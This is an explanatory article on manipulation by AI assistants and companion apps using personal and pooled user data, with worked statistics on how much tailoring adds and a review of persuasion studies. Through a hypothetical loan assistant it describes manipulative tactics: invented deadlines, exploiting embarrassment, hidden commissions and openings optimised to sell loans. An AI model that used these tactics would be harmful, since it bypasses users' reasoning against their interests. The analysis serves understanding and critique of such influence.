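# Manipulation by AI systems that use personal data and data pooled across users

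## The question and the terms it needs

Manipulation by AI systems means using chatbots, assistants and similar software to change what people believe or do by bypassing their reasoning. Psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers study it together with ordinary persuasion, since one system can do both in the same conversation. Companion apps and AI assistants hold two kinds of data that a human persuader lacks: long records of what each user has said, and records of how large numbers of users responded to what the system told them. The open questions are whether such systems can influence people more effectively than other people can, and how much of that influence comes from tailoring the message to the individual.

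Suppose a man has used the same assistant for a year. In spring he told it that he was overdrawn, in summer that his brother had refused to lend him money, and last week that his boiler had failed. Now he asks whether he should borrow £4,000 at 19% interest. The assistant has memory, meaning the service gives the model information from his earlier conversations. The company also holds records of millions of other conversations about money, some of which show what the user did next. Products on sale already come close to this. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, watch a user's connected email and calendar without waiting for a prompt and can pay for purchases once the user confirms, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

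The company could use its data in three ways here. It could use what it knows about this man, for instance by mentioning the boiler and proposing a repayment date just after his payday. It could also use data about people who resemble him to predict things he has never said. If most users who write about overdrafts as he does fear embarrassment in front of their families more than paying interest, he may well be the same. And it could learn from everyone's responses what works, perhaps that more people accept a loan when the answer opens with the monthly payment rather than the total cost.

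Personalisation means changing what a system says according to what it knows or infers about the individual user. This includes facts he mentioned, such as the boiler, and facts the system inferred, such as his embarrassment. Pooled data are data gathered from many users and used to decide what to say to any one of them. Outcome data are records of how people responded to what a system told them, such as a changed opinion, a purchase, a longer conversation or a thumbs-up. The monthly-payment opening comes from pooled outcome data and needs no personalisation, because the company could send it to every user. An experiment that finds little benefit from personalisation therefore does not show how much a company could gain by testing replies on millions of people and keeping the ones that work.

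Companies learn from use at this scale. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in a post that appears in CIOL's *ChatGPT Passes 900 Million Weekly Users as Paid Base Grows* (2026), "As more people use ChatGPT, we learn faster too." He was referring to improvements in speed, reliability and how natural the answers are, not persuasion, but records of what users liked could be used for either purpose.

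### How many people use these systems

According to Mediasat, OpenAI told reporters on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February. Google reported one billion monthly users for its Gemini app in August 2026, and Meta reported more than a billion for Meta AI in autumn 2025. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* presents these figures together but warns that weekly and monthly counts are not comparable. A monthly count includes people who opened the app once. Time spent may matter more for influence than the number of users. Sensor Tower (2026), a market research firm, projected that people would spend 36 billion hours in generative AI apps in the first half of 2026, compared with 17.2 billion a year earlier.

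Companion apps are chatbot products designed for friendship, romance or emotional support. According to Rijo's *Explaining companion chatbot* (2026), a companion keeps the same character and relationship across conversations, whereas an assistant's session ends with the answer. User numbers for companion apps are smaller than those for assistants and less reliable. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, gives a figure of tens of millions of users. Digital Magazin's *KI-Companion-Apps 2026*, a trade-press guide from February, gives Character.AI 20 to 28 million monthly users and Replika more than 40 million registered users, of whom about 500,000 pay. Registration totals include people who signed up and left, so the Replika total is a poor guide to current use.

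An assistant might influence a person strongly because it can combine a long record of that person's life with the reactions of all its users, and can return to a subject over months. Bengio and colleagues report that training a model on whether it convinced people also makes it more persuasive, and people who spend longer with AI systems and use them in more personal ways seem more likely to find them convincing.

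The case against starts with the experiments on personalisation reviewed in the same paper. Some found a gain of about 3 percentage points, and others found little or none. Outside the laboratory, people also hear competing views and bear the consequences of their own mistakes, which gives them reason to resist manipulation.

### Persuasion and manipulation

The central definitions follow a framework from Google DeepMind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour, with good reasons or without. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning, for example by deceiving them or by exploiting a bias or an emotional weakness. Rational persuasion offers facts and sound reasons, and it succeeds only if these survive the person's scrutiny. An assistant that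 sets out the full cost of the loan and names a cheaper lender is persuading rationally. It is manipulating if it invents a midnight deadline, or if it brings up the brother's refusal to make the man feel that nobody else will help him.

The framework also separates process harm from outcome harm. It holds that manipulation always does process harm, because it undermines the person's ability to deliberate. Outcome harm requires that the attempt succeed and that the new belief or action be bad for the person. Either can occur alone. The man may see through the midnight deadline and close the app, suffering only process harm. Or he may take the loan on honest advice, lose his job a month later and default, suffering only outcome harm. Akbulut and colleagues measure the two separately, counting manipulative cues in the model's replies and tracking changes in belief and behaviour. In their experiments,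 more cues did not reliably lead to more change. The European Union's AI Act focuses on outcomes. Article 5 prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

Personalisation can fall on either side of this line. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), on which the 2026 framework builds, attributes little inherent process harm to it. Giving someone with a history of burnout the reasons for a break that apply to them is good advice. But knowledge of the person also makes manipulative tactics more effective, since a system can direct fearmongering at a user it has identified as prone to anxiety.

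Philosophers have not agreed on what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups most accounts into influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure. If bypassing reason means leaving no room for deliberation, hardly anything qualifies, since even the victim of a guilt trip is still thinking. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as hidden influence, but most people call nagging and guilt trips manipulative even though they are obvious. On the trickery account, as *Interpersonal Manipulation* states it, a manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator thinks are norms of belief, desire or emotion. That requires a manipulator with views about good reasoning, and it is doubtful that a chatbot has any if it has merely learned which replies get people to agree. El-Sayed and colleagues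 avoid this requirement by defining manipulative outputs by how they are likely to influence the reader. Akbulut and colleagues bring back some of the problem when they write of "deliberately" subverting a person's autonomy, because the word implies intent.

Suppose now that the assistant earns a commission on the loan, hides this, and gives only accurate reasons for borrowing. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) treats the covert pursuit of an undisclosed objective as critical to manipulation, so by that standard the man has grounds to say he was manipulated. The answer is less certain under DeepMind's framework, which calls for transparent goals in rational persuasion but defines manipulation by what happens to the target's reasoning. Sources also disagree about how manipulation relates to persuasion. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes the two as overlapping and does not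 treat manipulation as a type of persuasion.

Framing is a harder case. Patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear of a 90% survival rate than of a 10% death rate, and philosophers disagree about whether a surgeon who exploits this is manipulating them. One defence is that some framing is unavoidable. The assistant, too, must put either the monthly payment or the total cost first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that passengers in a crowded subway car cannot help bumping into each other, but they still may not deliberately shove a rival out of the door. This reply has some force against a company that picks its opening line because outcome data show that the line sells loans.

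In practice, the two kinds of influence also occur together. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence and shames the client about their body in the same session. Most experiments therefore measure persuasion as a whole, so readers can't tell from the size of the effect how many people were persuaded for good reasons.

### Measuring influence

A company cannot learn how persuasive its assistant is by comparing users with non-users. Sensor Tower reports that Amazon shoppers who use Rufus, the store's AI assistant, buy at nearly double the rate of those who do not, and takes this as a sign of AI's value. But people who open a shopping assistant may already have decided to buy something. Random assignment removes this problem because researchers decide by lot who talks to the system and who goes into a control group, so on average the groups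 differ only in what the researchers gave them.

The result depends partly on what the control group does instead of talking to the AI. In the experiments of Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read cards that argued for one side, so the results measure how much more effect a conversation has than reading the cards, rather than its effect compared with no intervention. The health cards were unusually convincing, which may be one reason the AI seemed weak in that domain.

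The persuasive effect is the difference in average opinion or behaviour between people exposed to the persuasion and the control group, usually measured in percentage points. If 20% of the control group take a loan and 30% of those who consulted the assistant do, the effect is 10 points. Many studies also use "points" for changes on a scale from 0 to 100, where an effect of 10 points could mean that everyone shifted slightly or that a few people shifted a lot.

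Other studies report odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the odds ratio divides the odds in the treated group by the odds in the control group:

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Here p₁ is the share of treated people who act and p₀ is the share in the control group. Suppose 1% of the control group accept a risky loan and 3% of the assistant's users do. The odds rise from 1/99 to 3/97, a ratio of about 3.1, while the share who accept rises by 2 percentage points. If 40% of the control group had accepted, the same ratio would have meant a rise to about 67%, or 27 points. Readers therefore can't tell from an odds ratio how many people changed their decision unless they also know the control group's share.

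In a milder example from the DeepMind data, the odds ratio was 1.25 both for signing a petition and for donating money when the model had a goal but no instruction to manipulate. Signing rose by 5.2 points, from 33.6% to 38.8%, while donating rose by 2.5 points, from 12.1% to 14.6%, a result statistically compatible with no effect. Akbulut and colleagues use thresholds to turn a 0–100 scale into yes-or-no outcomes, so a person whom the model moves from 49 to 51 counts as having changed sides, while one who goes from 60 to 79 has not moved far enough to count as holding a stronger belief.

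The added effect of personalisation is the effect of a system's personalised message minus that of the same system's unpersonalised message. Measuring it takes at least three groups. Suppose 20% of a control group take the loan, compared with 30% of those who get the assistant's standard answer and 33% of those who get an answer written around their own circumstances. The personalised assistant has a total persuasive effect of 13 percentage points, of which personalisation adds 3. A study with only the control and personalised groups would find the total effect but could not show how much of it was due to personalisation.

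Pooled data can widen the gap between the two measures. If the company uses outcome data to improve every answer, the standard version might rise to 36% and the personalised one to 39%. The added effect would still be 3 points, even though the assistant would be much more persuasive.

### What "more effective than humans" can mean

If a loan broker persuades 20 of every 100 people and the assistant persuades 5, the broker is four times as effective per conversation. But if the broker's time costs £40 a conversation and the assistant's reply costs 10p, each persuaded borrower costs £200 with the broker and £2 with the assistant. If the broker sees 1,000 people a year and a million ask the assistant, the broker changes 200 decisions and the assistant changes 50,000. Separate brokers also push their clients towards different lenders, while a single system can push everyone towards the same one.

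Bengio and colleagues point out that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, so cheap text does not necessarily make persuasion cheap. This matters more for a political leaflet, which has to be distributed, than for an assistant that its user already opens every morning.

The choice of human matters as well. AI systems have at least matched non-experts in many experiments, and experts in some tests of written text. But an amateur paid to argue with a stranger is a weak comparison, and outperforming one is no evidence that the assistant would persuade a borrower better than his brother could. An experienced broker has seen hundreds of borrowers, which gives him a small stock of pooled data. A friend has personal data, such as the memory of the borrower's overdraft. He has also earned some trust and will still be around if the loan goes wrong.

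## How much tailoring can add, and what data from other people contributes

Tailoring adds persuasive effect only if different people respond best to different messages. Suppose the company behind the loan assistant can have it open an answer about borrowing with either the monthly payment (opening A) or a promise that the borrower's family will not hear about the loan (opening B). Half of the people who ask worry mainly about cash, and half mainly about embarrassment. The table shows the persuasive effect of each opening on each group, measured as the rise in the percentage of people who take the loan.

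| | Worried about cash | Worried about embarrassment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening A | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Opening B | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Better opening for each group | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |

With one opening for everyone, the company can gain 4 points at best. If it knew each borrower's type it would send A to the first group and B to the second, and gain 5.5. Personalisation can therefore add at most 1.5 points. The general formula, where e(i, m) is the effect of message m on person i, is:

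ceiling = average over i of [max over m of e(i, m)] − max over m of [average over i of e(i, m)]

The first term is the result of sending each person the message that works best on them, and the second is the result of sending everyone the message with the best average effect. The two are equal, and tailoring gains nothing, when the same message works best on everyone, even if their responses differ a great deal. For example, if A moved the two groups by 20 and 6 points while B still moved them by 3 and 5, the company would send everyone A and would gain nothing from knowing a borrower's type.

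In practice the company has to guess each borrower's type. If it guesses right 70% of the time, borrowers worried about cash gain 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.1 points on average, and those worried about embarrassment gain 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.1, which makes 4.6 overall. So tailoring with 70% accuracy adds only 0.6 of the possible 1.5 points. Tailoring by coin toss, which is right half the time, would add nothing.

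Wrong guesses do more harm when one message is better on average. Suppose the company improves opening A so that it moves the two groups by 8 and 4 points. Sending A to everyone gains 6 points and perfect tailoring gains 6.5, but acting on the 70% guesses gains only 5.6. The company would do better to ignore the guesses. Improving a standard answer can therefore reduce how much personalisation adds.

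### A rough formula for many messages

With more messages and finer differences between people, a simple approximation is:

gain from tailoring ≈ r × σ × E(K)

Here σ is the standard deviation of individual responses around each message's average effect, and r is the correlation between the responses a system predicts and the real ones, from 0 for useless predictions to 1 for perfect ones. K is the number of messages, and E(K) is the expected maximum of K independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. E(K) is about 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

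A system can't observe a person's response in advance, so it picks the message with the highest predicted response. The spread of well-calibrated predictions is only r times that of the responses, because a weak predictor's estimates for nearly everyone must be close to the average. The highest of K such predictions is r × σ × E(K) above the average, and the real responses match the predictions on average.

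With r = 0.3, a spread (σ) of 1 point and 10 messages, the gain is 0.3 × 1 × 1.54, or about 0.46 points. These inputs are invented for illustration, and the formula relies on the strong assumptions that all messages have the same average effect, that individual responses are normally distributed with the same spread for every message, and that a person's responses to different messages are independent. Responses aren't independent in practice, because some people are easier to persuade of anything. General persuadability doesn't affect which message is best for a person, so σ should exclude it.

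Equal averages are an even less realistic assumption. If the average effects of the messages themselves vary with standard deviation s, the expected gain over the best uniform message becomes:

gain from tailoring ≈ [√(s² + r²σ²) − s] × E(K)

If s is 1 point and the other inputs stay the same, tailoring adds about 0.07 points instead of 0.46. Sending everyone the message that works best on average adds 1.54 points over picking a message at random. On these numbers, knowing what works in general adds more than twenty times as much as then tailoring the message to each person. A company can learn what works in general only from many people's responses.

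### How many people it takes to find out

Suppose borrowers rate their interest in the loan from 0 to 100 after reading one of two openings, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. The company assigns n people at random to each opening. The standard error of the difference, or the typical error due to chance, is 25 × √(2/n). The company needs 5,000 people per opening, or 10,000 in all, to reduce it to 0.5 points. Even then, the 95% margin of error is about one point either way.

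Tailoring requires knowing whether the difference between the openings varies between two groups of people, which is harder to measure. With N people in two equal groups, each combination of group and opening contains N/4 of them. The company subtracts one difference from another, so the errors of four averages combine, and the standard error is 100/√N. Reducing it to 0.5 now takes 40,000 people for one pair of openings and one trait.

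Researchers need fewer people if they ask for an opinion before the message as well as after it. If the two ratings have a correlation of 0.8, the unexplained spread falls from 25 points to 15, and the required numbers fall to 3,600 and 14,400. Without the earlier rating, a broker who sees 1,000 clients a year would need ten years to collect 10,000 cases and forty to collect 40,000, and would have to choose an opening by coin toss each time and record every result. A company whose assistant has a million such conversations a year could collect 10,000 cases in four days and 40,000 in about two weeks.

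Without the coin toss, the company could draw the wrong conclusion even from millions of logged conversations, because the assistant may have quoted the monthly payment mainly to people who already sounded keen.

Humans can also pool their experience, through sales manuals or political consultancies. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (2024) analyses an archive of 146 experiments in which 51 US campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. Organisations produced that archive by paying for surveys, whereas an assistant's owner can collect comparable records while providing its usual service.

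### Combining one person's record with everyone else's

A year of conversations with one man may contain only five occasions on which the assistant mentioned a deadline. Relying on those five alone would mean reacting to noise, while ignoring them would mean treating him as the average user. Statisticians compromise with partial pooling, which weights a person's own data against the prediction from the population:

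estimate = w × (own average) + (1 − w) × (population's prediction), with w = v / (v + q/n)

Here v is the variance of true responses between people, q is the variance of the noise in a single observation, and n is the number of observations of this person. Suppose that mentioning a deadline raises interest by 3 points on average in the population, that the true effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 2 (so v = 4), and that the noise in a single observation has a standard deviation of 10 (so q = 100). The man's own average over five observations is 9 points. His weight is then 4 / (4 + 100/5), or one sixth, and the estimate for him is 4 points. If his average were still 9 after 25 observations, the estimate would be 6, and after 100 it would be 7.8. His record gradually replaces the data from other people, but for most of that year their data gets more weight. The prediction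 from their data can also be more specific than an overall average, for instance a prediction for users who write about money as he does.

One real system of this kind is *IntelligentPooling* (Tomkins, Liao and colleagues, 2020), an algorithm for HeartSteps, a mobile health app that encourages people to walk. The algorithm is a contextual bandit, meaning that it repeatedly observes a situation, chooses an action and uses the result to make later choices. In HeartSteps, the situation includes the user's location and recent activity, the action is sending a walking suggestion or not sending one, and the result is the number of steps the user takes in the next 30 minutes.

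A bandit algorithm has to try options whose effects are uncertain, or it will never identify the ones that work. IntelligentPooling does this with Thompson sampling. At each decision, it draws a random value for every unknown effect from the range that still fits the data, then takes the action that looks best under those values. It therefore tries uncertain actions occasionally, and less often as evidence against them builds up.

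The model pools data by treating each user's responses as a set of population values plus a personal deviation. The algorithm keeps re-estimating how large those deviations tend to be, and the more users differ, the more weight it gives to each user's own data relative to everyone's. Tomkins and colleagues used simulated users, modelled on 41 sedentary adults from an earlier trial, to compare this method with learning separately for each user and with learning one policy for all.

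In one simulation, a walking suggestion was the best action in most situations for half of the users and seldom the best for the other half. The algorithms weren't told which users were in which group. The version with one policy for all users sent suggestions to the two groups at nearly the same rate, 49% and 46% of the time, while IntelligentPooling sent them 59% and 36% of the time. Overall, IntelligentPooling's regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best action, was 26% lower than that of a state-of-the-art method. Learning separately for each user could also distinguish between users, but it took longer.

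In another simulation, users tired of suggestions and responded badly to them from the seventh week. The first cohort was still getting suggestions 30% of the time by its tenth week. The sixth cohort got them 6% of the time in its own tenth week, because the algorithm had already learned from earlier users' fatigue.

The live pilot was much smaller, with 10 people in a 90-day trial. The app sent no suggestions when they would have been unsuitable, so the algorithm could use only about 23% of at most 450 decision points per person. When Tomkins and colleagues ran the separate-learning version on the resulting data, its estimates hardly moved from their starting values, even though each user had contributed about a hundred decisions. The pooled estimates moved faster and still differed between users. One user seemed to benefit from suggestions in a situation where another showed little sign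 of benefit. The pilot was too small to show that the algorithm made anybody healthier. Differences like these may also arise by chance as the algorithm experiments, so *Did we personalize?* (2023) offers a resampling method for assessing whether an online learning algorithm has really personalised.

IntelligentPooling would work just as well if its actions were opening lines and its reward were signed loans. Tomkins and colleagues designed it for trials with a few dozen participants. With plentiful data, which an assistant with a billion users has, they expect more complex models to do better, such as models that rely most on data from users who resemble the person.

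### How much responses really differ

The value of tailoring depends on σ, the spread of individual responses, and much of the evidence comes from political advertising. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) report 59 experiments on 34,000 Americans, run between March and election day in 2016. Participants watched one or two of 49 real campaign advertisements, or a car insurance advertisement as a placebo, then rated the candidates and said how they would vote. The average advertisement moved opinion of the candidate it targeted by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Its effect on vote intention, 0.7 percentage points, was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

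Coppock and colleagues found little support for many researchers' suspicion that such small averages hide large effects on the right audience. After allowing for chance, they estimated the standard deviation of true effects across experiments at 0.07 scale points for opinion and 2 percentage points for the vote. When they split viewers by party and by whether they lived in a battleground state, the figure for opinion rose to 0.15 and the figure for the vote stayed at about 2. These spreads include differences between advertisements, so they overstate what a campaign could gain by choosing its audience. Democrats stood out for responding favorably to pro-Democratic advertisements, by about 0.11 points, but not measurably to pro-Republican ones. Republicans showed no corresponding pattern.

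The same experiments suggest how selective publication could have led earlier research to report more variation. If journals had printed only the statistically significant results, readers would have seen one large backfire in May, a large success in October and two more backfires that month, and theorists would have proposed explanations for each. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects the size of the October success from more than 0.5 scale points to more than 0.4. It also corrects seven other numbers, but none of the changes affects the paper's conclusions.

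But party and state are crude categories, and the experiments did not measure personality, moral values or interest in politics. A deeper limit is that different individual effects can produce the same average. An advertisement has an average effect of 1 point if it moves everyone by 1 point, but also if it moves half of the audience by 6 points and the other half by −4. Researchers who show each person an advertisement once can't tell these cases apart unless they also record the trait that separates the halves.

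Repeated exposure can show how the effects of persuasion differ between people. In *Heterogeneity in the effects of online persuasion* (2012), students rated novels presented with different sales appeals, such as expert endorsement, scarcity or popularity with other buyers. Each appeal worked on average, but its estimated effect was negative for many participants. These differences between participants persisted over three sessions a week apart, which rules out passing moods as the main cause. Personality questionnaires explained only a small part of the differences. If this holds outside a book-rating exercise, a system with records of how a person reacted to past appeals could predict more than one with data only on the person's traits. It would also make σ much larger than political advertising suggests, at least for sales appeals on products about which people have no settled opinion.

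Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested what a campaign gains by matching its advertisements to voters. They showed more than 23,000 people video advertisements about either a US immigration bill or universal basic income, and trained a model to predict which advertisement would work on whom. They then gave more than 5,000 new people the advertisement the model chose, the one that worked best on average, a random one, or only basic information. According to the MIT News article *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, matching on a single trait, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best advertisement. Matching on more traits, up to four, added nothing further. The advantage varied a good deal between the two policies, and was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign.

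This conflicts less with Coppock and colleagues' findings than it seems to, because the 70% is a relative increase. An increase of that size in their average effect of 0.7 percentage points would add about half a point. People were probably also less familiar with the immigration bill and basic income than with Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, so the choice of argument could matter more.

More traits do help in some settings. *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* (2023) used a statistical model to estimate the effect of sending each light-bulb buyer the energy-saving message that suited them. On a measure where lower means less energy, the estimated average was 1.84 when messages were matched on 20 traits, against 1.88 when everyone got the best single message. With 10 traits, the figures were 1.86 and 1.87. The results probably differ from the political study's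 because people's responses vary for different reasons. Party may capture most of what divides people over immigration, whereas no single trait does that for light bulbs.

Messages, by contrast, differ in effectiveness in ways that theory does not predict well. Hewitt (2022), in *What's at stake in political messaging?*, concludes from a set of large survey experiments that one message may be many times more effective than another for the same purpose. He could not reliably identify the strong messages with any of the theories he tested, and attempts to tailor the wording to different subgroups gave mixed results. The archive of campaign experiments also shows small but meaningful differences between advertisements, which common theories had limited power to predict. In the terms of the rough formula, s is worth exploiting, and finding the best message takes outcome data, which favours pooled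 data over personalisation.

Political campaigns struggle to get such data because they rarely learn how a particular person voted. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that a platform selling products has it easier, since it can see whether people bought them and keep adjusting its targeting. An assistant that can make payments for its users can also see what they buy and adjust in the same way.

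### Whether conversation raises the ceiling

The gain from tailoring grows slowly with the number of messages to choose from, so a chatbot that can say anything has less of an advantage over the fixed stock of advertisements in these experiments than one might expect. E(K) rises from 1.54 for ten messages to 3.24 for a thousand and 4.86 for a million. With r = 0.3 and a spread of 1 point, choosing from a million independent replies instead of ten would raise the gain from 0.46 points to about 1.5. Rewordings of the same argument are not independent, so they would add less.

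Tailoring can fail to help even when there are many messages to choose from. *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?* (Sorace, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) describes a British study in which thousands of climate messages could be assembled from interchangeable parts: an emotional opening, a promised benefit and policies for five areas such as transport and housing. Respondents chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers used their choices to train a model that assembled a message for each individual, and to build a single message from the most popular parts. In a second experiment, the single message raised support for net zero policies from 42% in the control group to 52%. It comfortably beat the individual messages, which did better only among people who already favoured climate action. When the researchers instead sent people messages they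 were likely to dislike, support fell by more than the well-matched messages had raised it. Personalisation may be more useful for putting people off a policy than for winning them over.

A better argument for dialogue is that it raises r and σ. If the man with the broken boiler tells the assistant that he can't face asking his brother again, the assistant no longer has to infer his embarrassment from other people's messages. Raising r from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles the gain, whatever the number of options. Professional advertisements are written for wide audiences, so they may all suit much the same people. A reply to this man's own worry could affect him strongly but have little effect on most other borrowers, which is what a large σ means. The assistant can also watch how he reacts and try something else, while the formula covers only a single choice.

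But an assistant with no prior information about him receives the same remark, and its ordinary answer already fits the conversation, so his stored history has less to add. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews the field and describes the evidence as mixed. GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about the person it was trying to persuade, while other large studies found that targeting added little to a strong general prompt. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), neither tailoring nor interactive exchange was demonstrably more persuasive than one generic message.

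Open-ended dialogue also makes the testing problem worse. At 5,000 people per message, a company would need five billion trials to compare a million replies, and most replies in a conversation have never been used before in that exact form. The company would have to predict how an untested reply will do from the outcomes of similar ones, using a reward model. An assistant therefore depends more on records of other people's responses as it is allowed to talk more freely.

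## Messages written to fit a person's traits

To tailor a message, a system has to collect a record of what a person has written or done, infer traits from it, choose an appeal that should suit those traits, and write the message. For years, the writing limited the use of this method. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) point out in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* that software could already estimate people's personalities from their online activity, but somebody still had to write a separate advertisement for each type of reader. Language models now write these advertisements in seconds for almost no money.

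### Inferring traits from Likes and from chat

Early research used Facebook Likes, which users click to show approval of a page, a band or a film. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) gathered the Likes of more than 58,000 volunteers who had also given details about themselves and taken psychological tests. Given one Democrat and one Republican, their model could tell which was which 85% of the time. Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) then found that the model's judgements of personality had a correlation of 0.56 with people's own questionnaire answers, compared with 0.49 for judgements by Facebook friends. With 300 Likes, the model was more accurate than a person's spouse. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* (2023) cites this result as a reason to build tools that detect personality-based targeting.

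Predictions that are more accurate than a spouse's can still often be wrong. If scores are normally distributed, predictions with a correlation of 0.56 place a person on the correct side of the average about 69% of the time. That is close to the 70% accuracy in the earlier loan example, where tailoring achieved less than half of its possible gain.

Chats should reveal more about a person than Likes do. The marketing researcher Jake Teeny says in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion* (2026) that people often write to a chatbot as they would to a confidant, and that a chatbot could also prompt them for details that would help an advertiser. But a long record is hard to use well. In *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model people's earlier conversations with chatbots and asked it to predict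 which replies they would prefer. They scored it by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rises when a model finds more of the true cases and raises fewer false alarms. Their best method of using the history raised F1 only from 0.575 to 0.588, and summaries of a person's whole history made the predictions worse than no history. The record helped more when it consisted of survey answers. With it, the model predicted a person's answer to a new question correctly 53% of the time, compared with 44% without it.

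### Predicting which argument will work

A persuader doesn't need to name a person's traits if it can predict directly which argument will persuade them. Park and colleagues built their system mainly to make this kind of prediction, using ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. The system has to predict whether a given comment will earn a delta.

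A language model first uses the post to write a question about its author that the post doesn't answer. For a post on health care, the question might be whether the author values individual choice above collective benefit. A search program then finds the author's old posts and comments most relevant to that question, and another model condenses them into a short profile. A predictor bases its prediction on the profile, the post and the comment.

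The researchers used the deltas as a guide because nobody had labelled which old comments reveal how to persuade their author. For each post they generated several profiles, checked which led to better predictions, and trained the profile writer to produce more like those. They also scored each old comment by how well the profiles containing it had performed, and trained the question writer to find high-scoring comments. No author in the test data appeared in the training data, so the system had learned what to look for in a stranger's history from other people's changes of mind. This is an example of pooled data improving personalisation.

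Adding history raised Llama-3.3-70B's F1 score from 0.328 to 0.466, but a model that predicts success too rarely can raise its F1 just by predicting success more often. The AUC, the probability that the model ranks a successful comment above an unsuccessful one, is a better guide to choosing between arguments. (The 85% for Democrats and Republicans is also an AUC.) Llama's AUC rose only from 0.654 to 0.683. GPT-4o mini's fell slightly, from 0.642 to 0.630, while the smallest model tested gained the most, from 0.568 to 0.616.

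On the 70B model, demographic profiles reached an F1 of 0.384, well below the 0.466 of the trained profiles. An author's earlier comments on the same topic were not much help either, and the least useful comments were more likely to share the post's topic than the most useful ones. The most useful comments also differed across the three predictors. Of the five old comments most useful to one model, on average only about one was among the five most useful to another. It is therefore doubtful that the system had found a stable description of the author rather than whatever helped a particular model. ChangeMyView is also an unusual setting, since its users come to hear objections.

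### Matched messages against mismatched ones

Many experiments compare a message that fits the reader with one written for a different kind of person. This can exaggerate the effect of personalisation, because if the mismatched message is less persuasive than a generic one, the comparison counts that shortfall as a benefit of personalisation.

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known example. Facebook did not let advertisers target people by personality, so the researchers used Likes associated with personality traits instead. People who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted, and those who liked "Stargate" tended to be introverted. For a British beauty retailer, the researchers showed women in both audiences advertisements designed for extraverts or for introverts. The campaign reached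 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases. Of every 100,000 women reached, 15.1 bought something when the advertisement matched their audience's personality and 9.8 when it did not, an odds ratio of 1.54. The difference is one extra purchase for about every 19,000 women.

A second campaign advertised a crossword app to 84,176 people, using advertisements that either matched or mismatched their openness, meaning their taste for novelty over convention. Of the people shown matched advertisements, 0.66% installed the app, compared with 0.51% of those shown mismatched ones. Most of the difference came from people low in openness, and it was not statistically significant among those high in openness.

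Critics argued that these results refute psychological targeting. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues reject that argument in *Reply to Sharp et al*. The dispute is partly about which number matters. Almost nobody who saw the beauty advertisements was persuaded to buy anything, but the retailer paid £8.32 per sale when extraverts saw the extraverted advertisements and £15.93 when introverts did, a difference that would matter a great deal to an advertiser.

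### Who saw the advertisements

A more serious objection, from Eckles, Gordon and Johnson, is that the researchers did not assign users to advertisements at random. They chose the audiences, but Facebook's delivery system picked the people within each audience, favouring those it predicted would respond. Some people may also have seen both kinds of advertisement. Suppose the extraverted audience includes some women who buy cosmetics every month and many who rarely do. If the system happened to show the lively advertisement mostly to the regular buyers, that advertisement would sell more even if personality made no difference.

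In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and her co-authors accept that delivery algorithms can threaten field studies in general, but consider them unlikely to explain why each advertisement did better with its own audience, a finding that recurred across campaigns with different methods. If one advertisement had reached better customers in both audiences, it would have done better with both. This makes delivery algorithms less likely to explain the whole pattern, but a system that optimises each combination of advertisement and audience separately could still produce it.

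The researchers encouraged others to repeat the work with Facebook's newer tools for A/B tests, in which a platform compares two advertisements on separate groups of users, but those tools have the same weakness. *The A-B Test Deception* explains that a platform may assign users to advertisements at random, but its algorithm then determines which of them see the one they were assigned, so the people exposed to each advertisement can differ. *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024) warns researchers that this makes it impossible to separate an advertisement's effect from the effect of the platform's targeting. An AI assistant's owner could avoid the problem more easily, because everyone who asks the assistant about a loan gets an answer.

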